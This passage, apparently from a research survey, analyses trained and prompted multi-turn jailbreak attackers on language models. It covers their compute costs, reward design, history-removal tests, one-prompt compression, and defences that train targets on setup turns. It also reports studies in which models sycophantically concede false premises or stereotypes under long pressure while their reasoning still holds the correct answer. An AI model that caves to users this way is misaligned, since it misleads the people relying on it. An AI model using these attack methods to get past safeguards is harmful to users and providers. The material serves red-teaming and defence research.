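Retries also helped the untrained attacker less than independent attempts at equally hard goals would. At 23.1% per attempt on Llama, three such attempts would succeed 54.5% of the time, but the measured rate was 40.9%. If each set of three attempts were independent, nine attempts would reach about 79%, the rate TRACE achieves with one. Matching TRACE would probably take more than nine, because the goals left after three failures tend to be the hard ones.

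A tester who stops at the first success would need about five untrained conversations per goal on average, or around 20 more target calls than one TRACE conversation. At that rate, the calls saved would equal TRACE's 13,000 training calls after roughly 650 goals. A preliminary run of similar length would double that number.

The compute a test takes also depends on how early an attack succeeds. In Park and colleagues' tests, the first success came on turn 1.67 on average for their dynamic attacker and on turn 3.06 for SEMA. With Qwen3Guard, the judge used in training, the averages were nearly equal, at 1.43 and 1.56. These averages cover only successful attacks, so they don't give the total compute per goal.

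### Comparisons at equal budgets

None of the experiments on DialTree, TROJail, SEMA, TRACE or DC-GRPO compares myopic and long-horizon attackers at equal total compute, counting the attacker, target and judge in both training and testing. Park and colleagues' comparison of immediate-only and future credit comes closest, because it held the number of training conversations fixed.

Future credit did better there, so it makes better use of the same number of conversations. But that doesn't show that full conversations were the best use of a myopic attacker's budget. Such an attacker can learn from the first reply without finishing the conversation, so it could have used the same 50 calls for opening messages on 50 different goals, or for more candidates at each turn.

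Counting calls also understates the cost of long conversations, because the target has to process the earlier exchanges at every turn. If each exchange has $L$ tokens and the system doesn't reuse earlier computation, a five-turn conversation requires processing about

$$L(1+2+3+4+5) = 15L$$

tokens, compared with $5L$ for five separate prompts. Equal calls could therefore mean three times as much processing for the conversation. Most systems can store and reuse part of this work, so the true ratio is usually lower.

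### Choosing how to spend a budget

Repeated short attempts are the better choice when each has a reasonable chance of success. If all goals were equally hard, five separate prompts would beat a five-turn conversation with an 85% success rate as long as each prompt succeeded more than 32% of the time. For a conversation with a 50% success rate, the threshold would be about 13%. Short attempts also suit a one-off test with a few hundred goals or fewer, which may be too small to justify training an attacker.

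When short attempts have almost no chance of succeeding, repeating them wastes the budget. In the two-path example, the direct request never scores above 0.3, so even a thousand repeats would not produce a clear break, while the setup path reaches 0.8 in two calls.

A trained long-horizon attacker is most useful when a developer can reuse it on many goals or targets, or when target calls are scarce. Commercial providers may limit requests or block users who trigger too many refusals, so DialTree restricts the number of messages in its tests. Training against a cheap local model avoids most calls to the commercial model, if the attacks transfer. Open-loop plans also help when a developer wants to test many targets, because the attacker can write the messages once and send them to every target.

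A tester can also combine the two, starting with short attempts and then using conversations only on the goals that remain. At AutoDAN-Turbo's success rates, about 29 of every 100 goals would remain on Qwen2.5-7B, but 96 would remain on GPT-OSS-20B. The tester could find out which case applies by trying a small sample of goals before any training.

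## Whether long-horizon attackers find gradual manipulation

Park and colleagues found that attackers trained on later rewards beat a greedy one, but they counted any harmful reply within five turns as a success. The extra successes could therefore have come from gradually changing how the target behaves, or just from better individual messages.

A failure is gradual if it depends on the accumulated conversation and disappears when a tester removes that history. Write $h$ for the conversation before the last turn, $m$ for the last message and $y(h,m)$ for the target's reply. With a success threshold $c$, a failure on goal $x$ is gradual if

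$$r(x,y(h,m)) > c \quad\text{but}\quad r(x,y(\varnothing,m)) \le c,$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty history. The setup path in the two-path example meets this definition if its follow-up fails when the attacker sends it alone.

A last message can also fail when sent alone for a trivial reason, such as referring to an earlier reply that is missing from the new conversation. A tester can avoid this by asking the same self-contained question before and after the original conversation. This comparison measures whether the conversation changed how the target responds, while resending the last message measures whether a particular attack needed its history.

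ASR@k measures neither, since it ignores both when a success comes and whether it needed any history.

### When the successes came

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* reports that DialTree's success rate rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth, then levelled off. The attacks that succeeded at the first turn can't have used gradual manipulation, but those that succeeded later might have.

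If the figures are cumulative, repetition could explain the whole rise, since a constant 26.1% chance of success per turn would give 70% by the fourth turn. If they are separate rates for each turn, later messages did work more often. But DialTree's attacker sometimes opens with a harmless pretext, which is unlikely to draw a harmful reply, so the rate would rise even if a direct request would have worked immediately.

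In one of the paper's examples, the attacker escalates gradually and fails, then succeeds on the fourth turn after switching to an unrelated way of evading filters. The fourth message might have worked on its own.

Under the HarmBench classifier, DC-GRPO first succeeded on turn 1.67 on average, and SEMA on turn 3.06. At least about a third of DC-GRPO's successes therefore came on the first turn. If a share $p$ did, the rest took at least two turns, so the average is at least $p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$, and $p$ is at least $2 - 1.67 = 0.33$.

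| Target | Average turn of first success | Minimum share on turn one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.26 | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.43 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.44 | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.02 | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.20 | 0% |

On three of the five targets, most successes therefore involved no conversation history. Successful attacks took longest on Gemma, where future credit had also helped most, so preparation may have mattered more there. Even so, the average success took only about two turns.

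SEMA's later successes aren't necessarily gradual either, because the request can come at the end of a plan. Their timing also depends heavily on the judge. SEMA's average turn of success falls to 2.38 with WildGuard as judge and to 1.56 with Qwen3Guard.

### How a summed reward pays for speed

DC-GRPO's training conversations always last five turns, and every harmful reply adds to the total reward. An attack that scores 0.8 on every turn therefore earns 4.0, while one that scores 0 for four turns and then 1.0 earns only 1.0, even though its final reply is more harmful. If both kinds of attack work for a goal, training will favour the one that gets harmful replies sooner.

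Park and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, which removes the discount on later rewards. Training still favors early success, because succeeding early leaves more turns in which to collect further rewards.

Discounting would strengthen the preference. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, trained agents to assist simulated users and compared discounted and undiscounted totals. They describe the discounted version as encouraging progress earlier and in fewer turns. Their undiscounted total doesn't favour speed, because each reward measures new progress. An attacker's reward could work the same way if each turn earned only the increase in the harm score:

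$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-r_{t-1}) = r_T-r_0.$$

With $r_0=0$, this equals the final-reply reward. The attacker then earns the same total whether the score rises immediately or slowly.

DialTree's reward also doesn't depend on speed, since a success on any turn earns 1. But it doesn't encourage slow attacks either, and an attacker will tend to learn whichever route it finds first and can repeat reliably. This is a reasonable priority for many testers, because a target that fails immediately is easier to misuse than one that needs a long conversation.

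The timing comparison leaves out the immediate-only attacker, so it can't show how much the summed reward contributed to DC-GRPO's early successes. SEMA also used a different attacker model and wrote its messages in advance.

### Removing the earliest messages

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested directly how much history an attack needs. They took existing attacks, removed the earliest messages, and sent the rest to the target in a new conversation. The target wrote new replies, but the attacker's messages stayed the same. If $v$ is the original score and $\tilde v_k$ is the score from only the last $k$ messages, the effective horizon is

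$$H = \min\{k : \tilde v_k \ge v-\epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. An effective horizon of 1 means that the last message was enough by itself.

In successful two-turn attacks, the effective horizon averaged 73% of the original length for X-Teaming, which is prompted, and 68% for TROJail, which is trained. Each attack must have needed either one message or both, so the last message alone was enough in 54% of X-Teaming's attacks and 64% of TROJail's.

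On average, 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming needed 51% of their messages, or about 2.6 messages each. At most 61% of these attacks could have needed only the last message, since a higher share would bring the average below 2.6 even if all the others needed all five. At least 39% therefore needed some of the earlier messages, though often not all of them.

TROJail's outcome reward encourages long setups, but its attacks didn't depend on more of the earlier conversation than X-Teaming's did. The comparison is loose because the two attackers faced different targets and judges. Testing a greedy attacker in the same way would show more clearly whether training on later rewards produces more gradual failures.

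Chance can make an effective horizon look too short. If each of the four shortened versions of a five-turn attack had a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Wei, Lee and Erichson suggest repeated replays to make the estimates more reliable.

They also point out that replaying an attack is easier than discovering it. The attacker may have learned something about the target from the removed messages that helped it work out what to ask later, even if those messages didn't make the target easier to manipulate.

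Extra history can also make an attack less effective. Wei, Lee and Erichson gave failed five-turn attacks another five turns from different starting points. Across six targets, X-Teaming's success rate rose by 8.8 points when it continued from the full conversation, by 10.5 when it returned to the highest-scoring turn, and by 17.4 when it returned to that turn and kept only the messages needed to reproduce the score. If long conversations steadily weakened safeguards, removing history should have made the attacks less successful. However, the budgets weren't equal, because finding the messages to keep took extra calls to the target.

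In another experiment, training TROJail's attacker with less outcome credit for messages outside the effective horizon raised ASR@3 by an average of 6.9 points across nine combinations of target and benchmark. Removing that credit completely helped in five combinations and hurt in the other four, so early messages still deserved some credit. Reducing the credit makes the attacker stronger by the usual measure, but it also steers training towards attacks that need less history.

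### Compressing a conversation into one prompt

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a method called M2S, which takes a human red-teamer's conversation with a target and puts every message the red-teamer wrote into a single prompt, without the target's replies. They applied three fixed prompt layouts to 537 conversations in which the red-teamer had succeeded. The table gives success rates in percent.

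| Target | Original conversation | Single prompt, range over layouts | Best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 68.2–85.8 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0 | 59.2–63.1 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1 | 86.8–88.8 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2–88.6 | 95.5 |

In the last column, single prompts get three chances and the conversation gets only one, so the column overstates the advantage of single prompts. Averaged over the layouts, single prompts did about 7 points better than conversations on GPT-4o and 8 points better on Mistral, but 5 points worse on Llama and 2 points worse on GPT-4o mini.

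These attacks therefore didn't usually depend on the target committing itself one reply at a time. But M2S changes the form of the earlier messages while keeping most of their content, so it doesn't test whether an attack would work without that content.

The conversations were also at a disadvantage because Ha and colleagues used the same recorded ones on all four models, so the messages couldn't adapt to each model's replies. Some tactics, such as responding to a refusal, seemed to need a live conversation. A low threshold for success may also hide differences in severity. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the original conversations received the highest possible harm score, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of the single prompts.

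Two other projects describe conversational attacks as exploiting context or weakening safeguards, but test this less directly. *MultiBreak* describes messages that look benign alone but work within a conversation. But its comparison used different single-turn prompts for the same goals instead of resending the last message by itself. *AutoAdv* attributes later successes partly to safeguards eroding over the conversation, but repeated attempts could produce the same pattern.

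### What happens after the fifth turn

Better evidence of slow failures comes from studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user rather than tell the truth. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to play a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions with a false premise and 100 that assumed a stereotype. A target model "collapsed" when it asserted the false premise or stereotype as a general truth. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model had collapsed.

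| Model | False premise, 5 turns | False premise, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

A five-turn test would have found no collapses by GPT-5.6 Terra on the stereotype questions, but the model collapsed on a fifth of them within 25 turns. These models nearly always gave the correct position in their first reply, so the later failures depended on something in the conversation. The false-premise figures, however, include 2% to 8% of questions on which the first reply did not give the correct position.

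One persuasive message, rather than accumulated pressure, could still explain that result. If each challenge had the same chance of working, total collapses would also rise with conversation length, but the collapse rate among the remaining questions should stay level or fall as the easier ones drop out. Gemini's rate rose. After five turns, 49 false-premise questions remained, and Gemini collapsed on 42 of them over the next five. Equally effective retries don't easily explain this increase, but the simulated user may also have produced better arguments as it had more replies in its context.

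GPT-5.6 Terra's collapse rate on the remaining false-premise questions fell from 27% between turns 6 and 10 to 15% between turns 11 and 15. A drop in how firmly a model held its position also did not reliably predict a later collapse, though it probably would if models slid steadily towards agreement. Resending the challenge that preceded the collapse in a new conversation would help show whether the model gave in to accumulated pressure or to a good argument.

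Adapting to the target's replies seems to have helped. On DeepSeek's false-premise questions, fixed scripts caused collapse within five turns in 20% of cases. The simulated user did so in 33% of cases when Tang and colleagues limited it to the same four strategies, and in 50% when it could use its full range. SEMA's success with fixed plans may therefore not carry over to long arguments.

When the targets' reasoning was visible, it still included the correct position in 50% to 89% of collapses, depending on the model and type of question. The models often seem to have conceded while still knowing the right answer. A person agreed with the automated judge on 88 of 100 sampled replies, so the exact rates may be off.

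Such rates may also overstate the problem in ordinary conversations. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark that scores unwarranted agreement separately from empathy, describes SPINE's conversations as nearly continuous cross-examination. Longer pressure also doesn't always make sycophancy worse. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, Grok-4.2-Reasoning's average rate of sycophantic reasoning fell from 37.13% under single-turn pressure to 10.85% under multi-turn pressure.

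### Beliefs before and after a conversation

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a conversation. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with information, GPT-5's stated position changed in 72.7% of cases.

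Models changed their answers even when nobody argued with them. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts from the opposing side. Models can also answer the same question differently by chance, but this probably explains little of GPT-5's shift, since GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions on political questions after doing research on the web.

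Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving models tasks in which each choice of tool implied a position. Stated beliefs changed early in the persuasion experiments, while behaviour kept changing over the ten rounds. An attacker rewarded only for what the target says in the first few turns could therefore miss some of the slower changes in behaviour.

A model should revise its view when it meets good evidence, so a changed belief is not necessarily a failure. *BeliefShift* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish good evidence from conversational pressure. It also matters whether a mistaken concession persists. According to research reviewed in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), models that have yielded once often keep agreeing on later turns. SPINE can't measure this because it stops at the first collapse.

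The longest tests so far have used prompted attackers, as the table shows.

| Test | Attacker | Usual length limit | Check on the role of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialTree | Trained | 5 turns | None |
| DC-GRPO | Trained | 5 turns | None |
| SEMA | Trained | 7 turns | None |
| TRACE | Trained | 5 turns | Deletes one earlier turn |
| Replays of TROJail | Trained | 5 turns | Removes the earliest messages |
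| Replays of X-Teaming | Prompted | 5 turns | Removes the earliest messages |
| SPINE | Prompted | 25 turns | Uses the first reply as a baseline |
| Belief-change tests | Prompted | 10 rounds | Repeats a question asked at the start |

Park and colleagues say they haven't fully evaluated substantially longer conversations. It is still unknown whether training on later rewards would find more of the failures that appear after 10 or 20 turns.

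### Tests at the laboratories

AI companies already test their models over several turns. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026) includes an automated behavioural audit and comparisons using Petri. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model simulates users and tool results, and a separate model judges roughly 30 aspects of the target's behaviour.

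The investigator can also rewind or restart a conversation. Restarting and asking only the last question would be an easy way to check whether a failure is gradual.

Recent system cards give mixed results. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that it performed similarly to Sonnet 4.6, but that concerns about a request's final goal came up earlier in conversations. Its card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports multi-turn behaviour in line with Opus 4.8's and fewer failures on a new multi-turn test of election integrity. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled multi-turn tests about as well as Mythos 5 but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, so single-turn and multi-turn safety can evidently change separately.

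OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026) reports safer replies in severe cases where the risk comes from the broader context instead of an explicit request. Such cases are closer to gradual failure, but context can also make a single message risky without any build-up.

In 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health to its evaluations of GPT-5. These tests mainly measure whether a reply contains disallowed content. Unhealthy reliance can also develop over many replies that each look acceptable, and a test of individual replies would miss this.

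### Judges and variety

The same weakness affects trained attackers. Park and colleagues' judge scores each reply separately against the goal, so their attacker isn't rewarded for harm spread over several replies that are each acceptable. Tang and colleagues found a related gap in their main measure, which would not count a collapse if a target recommended acting on a stereotype without stating it as a general truth. They added a separate flag for such advice.

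Judges can also give credit for harm that isn't there. With a summed reward, an attacker gains more from such an error because it can collect the undeserved score on every turn. This probably doesn't explain DC-GRPO's early successes, since the average first success came before the second turn under all three judges, including two that weren't used in training. But judges can share mistakes, so human checks are still useful. Three of the DialTree paper's authors rated 132 exchanges, and their ratings agreed substantially with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement).

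Beutel and colleagues' attacker, which was rewarded only for success, repeated itself, and even a perfect judge wouldn't prevent this. A multi-turn attacker that has found a quick, reliable route has little incentive to explore slow ones. *Not All Turns Matter* lists more varied strategies as future work.

DialTree reports new strategies found by reading its transcripts, including gradual escalation. That label describes how the messages change over a conversation, but it doesn't establish whether the target's failure depended on the earlier messages. Testing that would require removing them.

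A developer could reward gradual failures directly. One option is to subtract the score that the last message earns by itself:

$$R_{\text{gradual}} = r(x,y(h,m))-r(x,y(\varnothing,m)).$$

If the follow-up in the two-path example scores 0 without the history, the setup path earns 0.8. A message that scores 0.8 with or without the history earns nothing. But the attacker could exploit this reward by writing final messages that make no sense without the history. Replacing the final message with a fixed question, asked both with and without the history, would prevent this but require extra calls to the target.

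### Training a target on setup turns

TRACE also used its attacks to train a defence. It labelled the final turn of each successful attack as direct harm, and the earlier turns that the attack had needed as latent risk. It then trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer safer replies, with a different kind of reply written for each label. The table shows success rates on HarmBench, in percent.

| Training | ActorAttack | MUSE | TRACE | Average |
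|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.17 | 51.57 | 87.84 | 62.19 |
| MUSE's defence | 30.81 | 6.28 | 50.94 | 29.34 |
| TRACE's defence, final turns only | 17.61 | 1.26 | 10.06 | 9.64 |
| TRACE's defence, with setup turns | 15.72 | 1.89 | 9.43 | 9.01 |

The defence cut average attack success from 62.19% to 9.01%, or to 9.64% without the setup turns. (The paper prints the starting average as 58.63%, which doesn't match its three rates.) Each rate covers 159 HarmBench goals, so the difference between 9.01% and 9.64% is three successful attacks out of 477. Chance could explain the setup labels' small effect.

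*Not All Turns Matter* says the setup turns help the target intervene early. Attack success rate can't measure this, because a target that refuses only the final request gets the same score as one that intervenes three turns earlier. Early intervention may matter more when harm builds up without a clear final request, but these attacks all had a specific harmful goal.

The setup turns may also have improved accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Accuracy was 35.6% with them and 32.0% without them, compared with 34.2% before training. As with MUSE's defence, none of the capability tests measures how often the target refuses harmless questions.

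Yan and colleagues' results for MUSE were more favourable to intermediate turns, at least for Qwen under ActorAttack. The value of data from these turns may depend on how developers choose the turns and rewrite the replies.

Wei, Lee and Erichson also varied the reward horizon for TurnGate, a defence that reads the conversation and decides at each turn whether to block it. With TurnGate's original blocking threshold, training on later rewards helped. Once they chose the best threshold for each version, training on immediate rewards alone worked almost as well as using rewards from the whole remaining conversation. Every version read the same conversation history, so a defence can use a long history without needing a long reward horizon.
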